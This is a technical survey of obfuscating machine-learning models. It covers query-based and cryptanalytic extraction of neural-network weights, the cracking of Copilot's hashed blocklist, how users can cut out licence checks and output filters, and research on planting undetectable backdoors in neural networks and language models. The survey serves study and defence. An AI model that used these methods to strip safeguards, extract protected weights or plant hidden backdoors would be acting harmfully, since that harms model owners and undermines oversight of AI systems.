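A threshold rule quickly becomes evasive as its threshold rises. For example, a rule might have 1,000 weights, each randomly 1 or −1, and accept an input when enough of its 1,000 bits match the signs. If it requires at least 550 matches, about one random input in 1,200 passes. An attacker soon finds one and can then recover all the signs with a few thousand more queries, as with any near-match test. If the rule requires 600 matches, one input in seven billion passes, and finding one takes about two hours at a microsecond per guess. If it requires 700, the chance is about 2^-123, which is too small for guessing to work.

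The theorems apply equally to the last two rules. As the number of bits grows, a rule that requires 60% of them to match is evasive too, since the chance that a random input passes shrinks exponentially. An owner has to calculate this chance for the actual number of bits. As with decision trees, the chance also has to be small for inputs that an attacker would try. The spam filters that Lowd and Meek studied flagged 10% of legitimate email, and a spammer also has many spam messages to try.

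A classifier is harder to copy when one of its labels is rare. *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (2025) considers learners who draw random inputs and choose which to have labeled. If the rarer label occurs with probability p and the copy may be wrong on a fraction ε of inputs, the learner needs a number of labels at least proportional to min(1/p, 1/ε) + d·log(1/ε). The first term is the number needed to see the rarer label at all. It stops growing when p falls below ε, because a copy that always gives the common label is then accurate enough. The paper also proves that choosing among random inputs is hardly better than labeling them as they come, unless the learner has exponentially many to choose from. Learners who can make up their own inputs, as anyone with the code can, may need fewer labels.

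Many threshold rules on bits are neither evasive nor exactly learnable. For example, a rule with 1,000 positive 8-bit weights and a threshold near the middle accepts about half of all inputs. An attacker can query the rule on random inputs and use linear programming to find weights that fit all the labels. By standard learning theory, a number of examples roughly proportional to n/ε, where n is the number of weights, is enough for a copy with error ε. A 99% accurate copy of this rule therefore takes on the order of 100,000 examples. But the lower bounds for exact learning suggest that an attacker could not recover such a rule exactly with any feasible number of queries.

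Barak, Bitansky and colleagues' method of splitting a program into two parts applies here. The owner could publish an approximate copy of the classifier unobfuscated and obfuscate a second program that corrects its rare mistakes. The second program would have to recognise the inputs on which two similar threshold rules disagree. None of the constructions so far has a VBB proof for that, but nobody has ruled out such an obfuscator. The definition of Hofheinz and colleagues, which allows only functions that users can approximately copy, doesn't exclude threshold rules.

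The answer would matter little for an ordinary classifier, which is valuable for its accuracy on common inputs, because the approximate copy already reproduces that accuracy. Hiding the corrections would help only an owner whose secret concerns rare inputs.

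## Small neural networks

A neural network stacks linear rules in layers. Each neuron in a hidden layer computes a weighted sum of its inputs and adds a constant called the bias to get a value z. It outputs z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. This function, max(z, 0), is called ReLU, short for rectified linear unit. The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next, and the last layer returns scores, usually one per class.

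For many small networks, as for linear classifiers, anyone who can run the program can work out the weights, so hiding them in the code achieves nothing. Other small networks compute functions that no efficient algorithm can learn from queries, and some of those have no VBB obfuscator. The LWE theorem for compute-and-compare programs covers networks, but only if the program uses the network's output solely to compare it with an unpredictable string.

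### Finding a neuron by its bend

Along any straight line through the input space, the output of a ReLU network is a chain of straight segments. The slope changes only where some neuron switches on or off. Consider a network with one hidden layer of two neurons:

F(x₁, x₂) = 2·ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 3) − ReLU(3x₁ − x₂ + 1).

An attacker who keeps x₂ at 0 and raises x₁ finds that the output's slope jumps from −3 to −1 at x₁ = 3. A few queries on each side of (3, 0) give the output's gradient, which is (−3, 1) on the left and (−1, 5) on the right. The difference is (2, 4), so the neuron that switched on has weights in the ratio 1 to 2. Since its boundary passes through (3, 0), it must be the line x₁ + 2x₂ = 3.

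The bend doesn't show which side of the line the neuron is active on. With one hidden layer this doesn't matter, because ReLU(z) = ReLU(−z) + z. Choosing the wrong side changes the output only by a linear function, which the attacker can measure and add to the copy.

Daniely and Granot (2021), in *An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extracting a Three-Layer ReLU Network*, prove that if the program returns the network's exact score, their algorithm can rebuild a network with one hidden layer of any width, and the copy matches the original on every input. The algorithm makes O(d₁d + d₁·log(1/δ)) queries for d inputs and d₁ neurons. With 784 inputs and 64 neurons, d₁d is about 50,000, roughly the number of weights. The parameter δ measures how far the network is from degenerate cases, such as two bends in almost the same place. Daniely and Granot show that adding a random number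 between −2^-d and 2^-d to every weight almost certainly makes δ large enough for the algorithm to run in polynomial time.

They also exactly recover networks with two hidden layers, under two further conditions. The first hidden layer must have no more neurons than there are inputs, and a change in any of its neurons' outputs must always affect the score. Most networks meet the second condition if the second hidden layer is at least 3.5 times as wide as the first.

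For networks that meet these conditions, VBB security is trivial and protects nothing, as with the linear functions modulo 2 in the first section.

### A small network that queries miss

The conditions exclude some very simple networks. Chen, Klivans and Meka (2021), in *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries*, give an example with one input and three neurons:

F(x) = ReLU(x − a) + ReLU(x − a − δ) − ReLU(2x − 2a − δ).

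The output is 0 except on a small bump of width δ, between a and a + δ, where it rises to δ/2 and falls back to 0. Binary search doesn't help find the bump because the slope is 0 on both sides, so an attacker needs on the order of 1/δ queries to hit it. *Finite Probes Suffice* (2026) uses similar bumps to prove that for any finite list of inputs, there are two different networks with three hidden neurons that agree on every input in the list.

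If a is a random number between 0 and 1 and δ is 2^-100, such networks form an evasive class. An owner could hide the bump with the hashed blocks from the section on decision trees, and use each hash to unlock the value of a, from which the user can compute the output. So a few three-neuron networks have provable obfuscators in the random oracle model, but only because they amount to interval tests.

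The 2021 theorem of Chen and colleagues covers every network with one hidden layer, including those with bumps, because it requires only a copy with a small mean squared error on inputs drawn from a normal distribution. The algorithm can ignore a bump too narrow to affect that error. It runs in time polynomial in the number of inputs and neurons, the size of the weights and 1/ε, where ε is the allowed error.

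Deeper networks need stronger conditions. *Beyond Overparameterization* (2026) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for networks with any fixed number of layers, but the neurons must apply fixed-degree polynomials instead of ReLUs, and the score must be convex in the input. The number of queries can grow steeply with the number of layers L, because the exponent in the bound contains L².

### Attacks on trained networks

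Nobody has proved a theorem like Daniely and Granot's for deep ReLU networks, but cryptographers have recovered several trained ones. In 2020, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov proposed treating the problem as an attack on a cipher, with the weights as the key. Their attack uses exact scores and works one layer at a time, finding each neuron's weights up to sign and scale and then determining the signs. Once the attacker knows a layer, they can compute its outputs and attack the next layer as if it were the first.

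In a deep network, the attacker does need the right sign for each neuron, and trying every combination for a layer of 256 neurons would take 2^256 attempts. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) showed how to find the signs without this search. One of its methods changes the input to move a single neuron's value as far as possible, then infers that neuron's sign from statistics of the resulting scores. The method found signs in a network that classifies small colour photographs and has 3,072 inputs and eight hidden layers of 256 neurons.

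That experiment covered only the signs. According to *Navigating the Deep* (2025), earlier attempts to find the weights themselves had succeeded on at most three layers, and one had run for more than 36 hours without recovering the fourth. The paper traced the failures to equations that did not determine all the weights and to bends that the attack assigned to the wrong layer. Fixing both problems made it possible to extract trained networks from start to finish.

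Keeping the architecture secret doesn't prevent these attacks. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, guess the width of each layer and raise the guess until it fits. If a layer has 16 neurons and the attacker assumes 20, the weight vectors the attack recovers for the next layer end in exactly four zeros.

An attacker who sees only labels can't measure slopes, but can use the border between two labels, which consists of flat pieces and bends where it crosses a neuron's boundary. The attacker finds the border by binary search, as with a linear classifier, and then looks for the bends. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, sort the bends by neuron and compute each neuron's weights up to sign. They then find the sign, without further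 queries, by comparing the directions of the two flat pieces that meet at each bend. The neuron influences the labels only on the side where it is active, so the piece on that side tends to line up more closely with its weights. In a test where they supplied the exact weights of earlier layers, they found 506 of 510 signs using 50 bends per neuron.

They then extracted four networks using labels alone. Each has 784 inputs, 10 classes and hidden layers of 16 neurons. The training data were handwritten digits (MNIST) or pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST).

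| Training data | Hidden layers | Queries | Same label as the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4 | 2^32.31 (5.3 billion) | 98.477% |
| MNIST | 6 | 2^36.62 (106 billion) | 99.948% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 4 | 2^32.30 (5.3 billion) | 100.000% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 6 | 2^36.62 (106 billion) | 99.744% |

The attack recovered every neuron except those that are active on at most 1% of random inputs. Ito and colleagues measured agreement on random noise, so the figures don't show how often the copies agree on pictures of digits or clothes. Matching outputs don't prove that an attacker has the original weights, since different weights can give the same outputs. Recovering the original weights matters less for obfuscation, because a copy that computes the same function gives its holder everything VBB security permits a user to learn.

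Someone who has downloaded the program can easily make billions of queries. If one run takes a microsecond, a single processor core makes 5.3 billion runs in an hour and a half and 106 billion in 29 hours. If obfuscation slowed each run to a millisecond, these times would grow to about two months and three years, but using a thousand cores would cancel the slowdown.

### Limits of the attacks

*ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) notes that these attacks typically need 64-bit arithmetic and target relatively small or simple ReLU networks, and that they do not apply to the larger image networks it studies, which use 16-bit arithmetic. Rounding hides the tiny differences an attacker uses to compute slopes. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) goes somewhat beyond plain layers, with a label-only attack on LeNet-5, a small image network from the 1990s.

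Depth may also be a barrier to extraction when the attacker sees only labels. In *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025), Ito, Miura and Todo argue that neurons that are almost always active can make the work required grow exponentially with the number of layers, because these neurons rarely produce a bend. *Normal Alignment* (2026) claims to find all the signs in polynomial time, but finding signs is only one step of the attack.

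TraintoDefend, a 2025 defence against weight extraction, adds a penalty during training that makes neurons in the same layer have similar weights, so that the points where they switch on or off are hard to tell apart. The known attack then failed to extract the protected networks within 48 hours. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction*, found that the neurons still switched at separate points. The attack had failed because it attributed two switching points to the same neuron if about 10 of the 784 weights matched. When they compared all the weights and the bias instead, recovery of the first layer rose from 0% to 100% on six protected networks, with a relative error of at most 2^-22. They did not extract the later layers.

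A network that resists today's attacks because of its size, rounding or training may still be easy to learn. The attacks have been tested only on particular networks, so they don't prove that obfuscation is trivial for all trained networks. They do show that the owner of a small network can't assume its weights are secret to begin with.

### Networks that no algorithm can learn

Some small networks are provably hard to learn under standard assumptions. They are built from small groups of ReLUs that act as logic gates. For whole numbers s and t, ReLU(s − t + 1) − ReLU(s − t) equals 1 if s ≥ t and 0 otherwise. This is a threshold gate, so a network with L hidden layers can compute any circuit with L layers of threshold gates.

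Such circuits can compute pseudorandom functions, whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025), a survey, credits Naor and Reingold with proving that five layers of majority gates are enough if it is hard to factor products of two primes that both leave remainder 3 modulo 4. No efficient algorithm can then learn these circuits, even if it chooses its own inputs, because a learner that could predict the output on a new input could tell the function from a random one.

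This doesn't immediately carry over to networks, because a network also accepts fractions. An attacker could enter 0.5 where the circuit expects a bit, and the output might expose the weights. Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022), in *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, close this gap by adding two layers, using a technique of Daniely and Vardi. The new network first turns each real input into a bit, 1 if it is positive and 0 if not. ReLUs can't jump from 0 to 1 at a single point, so inputs in a narrow range still produce fractions. The network detects these inputs and subtracts enough from the score to make it 0.

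Because the additions contain no secret, anyone with access to the original function on bits can answer any query to the new network, including queries with fractions. An algorithm that could learn the network from queries could also learn the pseudorandom function, which is impossible.

Chen and colleagues proved in 2022 that if networks with L hidden layers can compute pseudorandom functions on bits, then no efficient algorithm can learn all networks with L + 2 hidden layers from queries, even to within a mean squared error of 1/16. Always answering one half would give an error of about 1/4. Under DDH, four layers of threshold gates are enough to compute a pseudorandom function, so networks with six hidden layers are hard to learn. Under LWE, networks with some constant number of hidden layers are also hard to learn.

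The paper also proves that networks with two hidden layers are hard to learn under learning with rounding, a relative of LWE, but only for a learner that receives random examples. Daniely and Granot's learner chooses its inputs, so the two results don't conflict. With chosen inputs, networks with one hidden layer are easy to approximate and those with six are hard in the worst case, but nobody knows exactly at what depth the problem becomes hard. Chen and colleagues connect this question to an old open problem, whether three layers of threshold gates can compute pseudorandom functions.

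### Why no theorem can cover all small networks

Obfuscation could in principle be useful for networks that can't be reconstructed from queries. But Barak and colleagues extended their impossibility theorem to circuits with a constant number of layers of threshold gates, assuming that factoring is hard. ReLU networks of constant depth can compute these circuits on binary inputs, so no VBB obfuscator works for all such networks. A security proof for small networks must therefore restrict the networks by more than their size.

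Excluding the contrived examples would not by itself prove that the remaining networks can be obfuscated. Goldwasser and Kalai's results on auxiliary input apply to every class of pseudorandom functions, including those that small networks compute. The pseudorandom obfuscation of Branco and colleagues doesn't help with trained networks, whose outputs don't look random.

General-purpose iO applies to small networks, since every network with finite precision is a circuit. It would hide the owner's ordering of the neurons, for example, because reordering them doesn't change the function. But it doesn't guarantee that the weights stay secret if they can be read from every network of that size that computes the function.

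The hard networks also differ from trained ones because their weights encode a cryptographic key and their outputs have no pattern for a user to exploit. A trained classifier is useful because it usually gives similar inputs the same label, and this regularity also makes it easier to copy.

### A network followed by an exact comparison

The theorem of Wichs and Zirdelis allows any efficient function f in a compute-and-compare program. So f can be a neural network, and its weights can follow any distribution. This avoids the problem that no one can describe trained weights as random draws. The only other requirement is that the target y be hard to predict, even for someone who knows all the weights.

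The program compares every bit of the output, so the owner must first make sure that the network f gives the same bits on any computer. To do this, the owner quantises the weights, scaling and rounding them to whole numbers, and fixes the rounding rule for every layer. The rest of the construction and its proof are the same as in the section on compute-and-compare programs. The user evaluates the network on FHE-encrypted weights and gives the encrypted output to a small obfuscated program that tests whether it encrypts y.

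Suppose a hidden neuron has trained weights 0.49 and −0.26. Multiplying by 4 and rounding gives 2 and −1. Let the quantised network have hidden values h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 3x₂ − 1), and outputs h₁ + 2h₂ and 3h₁ − h₂. On the input (3, 2), the hidden values are 4 and 2, and the output is (8, 10). If the target is (8, 10), the program accepts this input. It rejects (3, 1), which gives the output (5, 15). The user never sees the weights, hidden values or outputs.

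### What the pipeline costs

The following rough estimate assumes a network with 784 inputs, four hidden layers of 16 neurons, and 16 outputs of 8 bits each, which form a 128-bit string. The network has 13,568 weights. The user knows the input, so the first layer only multiplies its 12,544 encrypted weights by known numbers, which takes little compute. The other 1,024 weights multiply encrypted values.

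Some FHE schemes can apply a small table to an encrypted number, and the identity xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4 reduces each product to two lookups in a table of squares. That makes 2,048 lookups, plus at least 80 for the cutoffs and the rounding. At a tenth of a second per lookup, a plausible speed for one processor core, a single input would take about three and a half minutes, compared with about a microsecond for the unencrypted network. The encrypted time is estimated from the operation count, not measured. Numbers with more digits need slower lookups, which could make it several times longer.

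The encrypted evaluation takes far fewer resources than the small program, which has to decrypt the result and apply a pseudorandom generator. By the earlier estimate, even a branching program of 100 steps would need matrices of about a petabyte each. The whole pipeline has a security proof under LWE, but nobody could run it today.

If the weights don't need to be secret, the owner can drop both FHE and the LWE obfuscator. The user runs the plain network and compares a hash of its output with a stored hash of y. This takes a fraction of a millisecond and hides y in the random oracle model, again provided that y is hard to guess for someone who has the weights.

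### What the user gets

The obfuscated program outputs only whether f(x) equals y. It can release a message when they are equal, but it can't classify an image as a cat or a dog. The user also holds an encryption of the network's full output but needs the FHE key to read it. If the owner decrypts outputs on request, the program becomes an online service again, and the decrypted outputs help attackers as any other scores would.

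A class label can't serve as the target either. With ten classes, the target y has at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits of entropy, and an attacker can reach it by trying one example of each class. In Kluczniak's version of the obfuscator, reaching the target can let the attacker decrypt the entire network.

Comparing a longer output makes y harder to guess, but also harder for legitimate users to reach. Suppose the owner wants the program to recognise one particular object from photographs, and a new photograph changes each of the 16 output bits independently with probability 30%. All 16 bits stay the same only about once in 300 attempts, and the program rejects the photograph if even one bit changes.

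The owner can include an error-correcting sketch in f, as in the near-match tests, so that the program accepts outputs close to y. But the network's outputs must then meet the entropy conditions that biometric templates often fail.

### What an owner would have to prove

To use the LWE theorem, the owner has to show that y is unpredictable given the weights. This is easy if the owner draws y at random, but the network may have no input that produces y, in which case the program rejects everything. If y is the network's output on some secret input, the owner has to show that the outputs on such inputs have high min-entropy.

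Even a network that looks complicated can have an output with little min-entropy. Suppose the last layer also applies ReLUs, and each of its 16 neurons is active on 10% of inputs, independently of the others. Then all 16 outputs are 0 on about 18.5% of inputs (0.9^16 ≈ 0.185), so the 128-bit output has at most about 2.4 bits of min-entropy.

Testing can reveal such a failure but can't rule out subtler ones. If an owner runs a million realistic inputs and a particular output appears at most once, its probability is very likely below about one in 200,000. That is evidence for about 18 bits of min-entropy, far from 128. A proof would have to use the weights and some description of the inputs an attacker might try.

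An owner can check whether a network meets Daniely and Granot's conditions, but meeting them would show only that there is nothing to protect. If the network almost always returns 0, the owner could try to prove that it computes a near-match test or another evasive function with a known obfuscator, and that its secret is hard to guess. If the network makes ordinary predictions, none of the known VBB theorems gives useful protection, so the owner would need a new obfuscator and a proof that queries don't reveal enough to build a good copy.

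No one appears to have published a proof of any of these protective properties for a trained network.

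## Parts of models: hidden checks, locks and filters

Developers often ship a model with extra code, such as a licence-key check or a filter that blocks certain strings. These parts are small programs that may contain secrets, so an owner could try to obfuscate them even though no known theorem usefully protects the whole model. Existing theorems cover some of these parts, mainly those that compare an input with an unpredictable secret. But a part with a security proof is still useless if the user can delete it or if the rest of the model reveals its secret.

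### Why layers don't qualify

The model's own building blocks, the most obvious parts to obfuscate, give an informative answer to every input. A simulator can't imitate a layer by always answering 0, as it can an evasive program, because a layer returns a different list of numbers for almost every input.

A user can recover the weights of a linear layer, which multiplies its input by a secret matrix, as easily as those of a linear classifier that returns scores. If the layer has 1,000 inputs, 1,000 queries are enough, however well the owner hides the code. An embedding table turns each word or word fragment into a vector, so a user can copy a table of 50,000 fragments by entering each one.

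An attention block lets each position in a text collect information from earlier positions. In a simplified block with one attention head, the output at the second of two positions, with input vectors u and v, is (1 − a)·Bu + a·Bv. B is a secret matrix, and the weight a satisfies ln(a/(1 − a)) = vᵀM(v − u) for another secret matrix M. A user can recover B from inputs with only one position, where the output is B times the input, and then solve for a. For example, if one entry of Bu is 10, the same entry of Bv is 2, and the same entry of the output is 4, then a is 3/4 and vᵀM(v − u) is ln 3 ≈ 1.10. If v is 1 in entry i and 0 elsewhere, and v − u is 1 in entry j and 0 elsewhere, this value is the entry of M in row i and column j. With vectors of length 1,000, a user can recover both matrices in about a million queries. Real blocks have several heads, which makes the equations harder to separate,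 but every input still produces numbers that depend on the weights.

### Parts that almost always output 0

Some parts of a shipped model belong to classes with provable obfuscators. The table gives an example of a strong and a weak secret for each. For a device lock, the relevant entropy is Hamming ball min-entropy, because a guess close to the secret is enough to unlock it.

| Part | Provable class | Strong secret | Weak secret |
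|---|---|---|---|
| Licence-key check | point function | 25 random characters from an alphabet of 32 (125 bits) | known prefix and six-digit serial number (20 bits) |
| Blocklist | one point function per string | random 128-bit access keys | dictionary words (under 20 bits) |
| Device lock | near-match test | 512 random bits, up to 64 errors allowed (over 230 bits) | a reading that one device in 1,000 shares (10 bits) |
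| Ownership test | point function or digital locker | random 128-bit input | one image from a public collection of a million (20 bits) |

The six-word passphrase in the section on point functions, with about 77 bits, is impractical to guess, and 128 bits leaves a wide margin. Issuing many valid keys reduces that margin, by about 20 bits for a million keys. If those are 125-bit licence keys, a random guess matches one with probability about 2^-105.

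Blocklists usually fail this requirement. GitHub's AI programming assistant, Copilot, stored its 1,170 banned words as hashes, according to *Banned*, an article from New York University. Dolan-Gavitt (2021) adapted a password cracker to the list's format in *JtR cracker for Copilot slur list hash format*. The list included "Israel", "communist" and "socialist". A better obfuscator would not have hidden these words, because anyone can run a dictionary through the filter.

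A blocklist of random strings is different. Suppose a company wants to stop its model from printing the company's access keys, each 32 characters long. The filter can store a salted hash of each key and compare it with the hash of every 32-character stretch of the output. An output of 1,000 characters has 969 stretches, so at the hashing speed measured for point functions, checking them against one key takes about 0.2 seconds. If all the hashes share one salt, the filter can check every key in the same pass.

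This filter catches only exact copies, so a copy with one character changed gets past it. A near-match test could tolerate a few changes, but it couldn't catch a paraphrase. A filter that flags harmful requests by their meaning is an ordinary classifier. Anyone can write a request that it flags, so the theorems for evasive programs don't apply.

### Cutting out the check

A licence check is usually one line in a longer program, which runs the model if the check returns 1 and stops otherwise. A user who can read and edit the program can delete that line and run the model without a key. The obfuscator still meets its security definition, because the user learned nothing about the key, but the owner has lost the fee.

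Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, point out that if a model contains an unobfuscated password check, anyone reading its code can see both the check and the password. Obfuscating the check hides the password, but a reader can still see that there is a check.

Evasiveness even makes a filter easier to remove. If the strings on a blocklist are unpredictable, the filter outputs 0 on every input that someone who doesn't know them can find. Without understanding how the filter works, that person can replace it with a program that always outputs 0 and won't notice any difference.

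An owner might try to combine the check and the model so that users can't separate them. Kalavasis and colleagues show that if iO exists for circuits, it also exists for neural networks, so an owner could in principle obfuscate the model and the check as one program. But the definition of iO doesn't rule out a user separating them. With many small networks, a user could also rebuild the model from queries and leave out the check.

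### Ownership tests inside the weights

Many ownership tests rely on the model's own behavior, which avoids the problem of a separate line of code. The owner knows some secret inputs on which the model gives unusual answers, and shows them in a dispute. A single input proves little, because with ten classes an unrelated model gives the expected label about one time in ten. The probability that it matches on 20 independent inputs is about 10^-20.

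This helps only if a thief can't erase the behavior by training the model further. *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks* (2025) reports that most such schemes claim to resist removal "with little theoretical guarantee". Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, claim provable robustness for protocols that establish ownership, authenticate users and track unauthorised copies. Their claim concerns attackers who can only query the network, but a thief with a downloaded copy can also train it further.

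*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that the trainer of certain networks can hold a short proof of ownership, which anyone can check by running the model on two inputs. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can efficiently produce a valid proof, even with all the weights. The result applies to networks that take whole-number inputs from a limited range. Their first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, and the remaining layers neither stretch nor shrink distances too much. The trainer can show the proof only once, because everyone who sees it can copy it. Zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a verifier without revealing the secret, would let the trainer reuse it. The theorem does not cover a thief who changes the weights.

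Other theorems address whether rare hidden behavior of this kind can be detected. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) proves that if an efficient algorithm can learn a class of functions from random examples, a defender can efficiently tell whether a given input triggers a planted change, provided the change is rare enough and its trigger is random. It also proves that, assuming one-way functions and iO, no efficient defender can do this for all polynomial-size circuits. Kalavasis and colleagues conclude that such behavior can be undetectable even to someone who reads all the weights, if one-way functions and iO exist and honest developers also obfuscate their models with iO. Bogdanov and colleagues prove undetectability without iO for their restricted networks. Neither of the last two results covers a network that its developer trains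 and publishes in the usual way.

### A check that releases a key

An owner can give users a reason to keep a check by having it return something they need. For example, an owner who sells an adapter, a small file of weight changes that turns a public base model into a specialised one, can guard it with a compute-and-compare program.

1. Encrypt the adapter with an ordinary cipher under a random 128-bit key K, and publish the encrypted file.
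2. Draw a random 256-bit target y and a key s for a second cipher. Let f be the function that decrypts its input with s and returns the first 256 bits.
3. Publish an obfuscated program that releases K if f(x) = y.
4. Send each customer a licence code, which is y followed by the customer's name, encrypted under s.

A customer runs the program on the code, receives K, decrypts the file and adds the weight changes to the base model. A customer who deleted the program would have only an encrypted file.

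The security proof first replaces the obfuscated program with a simulated one that contains neither s nor K. The theorem of Wichs and Zirdelis guarantees that no stranger can tell the difference, because the target y is random and independent of f, K, the adapter and the base model. The encrypted file is then the only thing the owner has published that depends on K, so the security of the cipher lets us replace the file's contents with zeros. A stranger without a licence code therefore learns only the sizes of the program and the file.

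Using y itself as the file key would break the proof, which requires y to stay unpredictable to someone who knows K.

The proof is sound, but this version is too large to run. Releasing a 128-bit key takes 129 obfuscated programs, and by the earlier estimate, each would need matrices of more than a petabyte.

A digital locker is practical if f only has to return its input. The owner gives each customer a different random 128-bit code and publishes one locker per customer. A salted locker for K takes 80 bytes, so the lockers for 10,000 customers take 800 kilobytes, and the random-oracle proof covers all of them together. The owner must publish another 80 bytes for each new customer, whereas the compute-and-compare version never changes.

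The more general program would be worth using if f did a nontrivial computation, such as correcting a noisy reading from the customer's device before comparing it. It also hides f, which a locker can't do.

### After the release

Once the customer has the 16-byte key K, they can decrypt the adapter into an ordinary file of weights, then copy it, change it, merge it into the base model or publish it. They can also post K online, and anyone with the encrypted file can then open it. The owner can encrypt the next version under a new key but can't take back the current version.

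The names in the licence codes help only if a customer shares a code, because a shared key or adapter carries no name. Even a shared code may mislead the owner. In Kluczniak's version of the obfuscator, a customer who reaches y may be able to read f, and with it the cipher key s, and could then make a valid code with someone else's name on it.

Keeping the weights hidden while the model runs would take encrypted evaluation, with the drawbacks described for small neural networks.

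### Side information from the rest of the model

When only part of a model is obfuscated, the auxiliary input includes all the readable weights, so the proofs apply only if the secret is hard to guess even for someone who has those weights.

Wichs and Zirdelis use a standard lemma that ℓ bits of side information lower a secret's min-entropy by at most ℓ bits. If the side information is a model with seven billion 16-bit weights, it contains 112 billion bits, so the lemma guarantees nothing about a 128-bit secret. The model's owner has to argue instead that the secret is independent of the weights. If the owner draws a 128-bit licence key at random after training and never trains the model on it, the weights can't depend on the key, which keeps all 128 bits of min-entropy.

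The access-key filter shows how this can fail. The company wants the filter because it fears that the model memorised some keys from its training data. If it did, a user may be able to get the model to print them. The user can remove the filter from the model, generate a million strings that look like keys, and run the filter on each one. A match confirms a real key, so the filter helps the attacker. The company would do better to cancel the keys.

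The adapter is also closely related to the public base model from which the owner trained it. This doesn't weaken the key-release design, because a good cipher hides a file even from someone who knows a lot about its contents. Weight-masking schemes, which disguise the weights so that an untrusted graphics processor can compute with them, have no proof of this protection.

In *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) explain why these schemes are weak. A protected area of the main processor has to remove the mask from each result. With a fully random mask, this would take as much work as the original multiplication, so designers use cheaper masks that reorder or rescale columns, or change the matrix in a structured way. These masks preserve much of each column's direction, which still resembles that of the matching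 column in the public base model. Zhou and colleagues combined the base model with several differently masked copies of the same weights and a small amount of labelled data, typically less than 1% of the original training set. They obtained close copies of models that several published schemes were supposed to protect.

### Several parts together

An owner may publish a licence check, a blocklist and an ownership test with the same model. If each has its own independent random secret, the proofs combine easily, because the other parts are only side information that is independent of that secret.

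This argument fails if the owner reuses a secret, for example by publishing both the key-release program with target y and a yes-or-no check that accepts only y. The check lets anyone confirm a guess at y, so the theorem based on LWE alone no longer covers the key-release program. The owner can restore the proof by giving each program a different block of a pseudorandom generator's output on y, as Wichs and Zirdelis do when they release a message.

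Programs that release each other's secrets cause a harder problem. Suppose an owner sells two adapters and wants either licence code to open both. The first program could release the first file key and the second code, and the second program could release the second file key and the first code. To simulate the first program, the proof requires the first code to be unpredictable given the second program, but the second program contains that code. The same problem arises if the proof starts with the second program.

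An encryption scheme that is secure in normal use can be insecure in such a cycle. Wichs and Zirdelis construct a scheme that is secure in normal use if LWE is hard, but anyone who sees its keys encrypted under one another in a cycle can recover all of them. They also study a standard conversion that makes such cycles safe in the random oracle model, and build a scheme for which the conversion fails with every actual hash function. Both schemes are contrived. The owner of the two adapters can avoid the cycle by having each program release both file keys and no codes.
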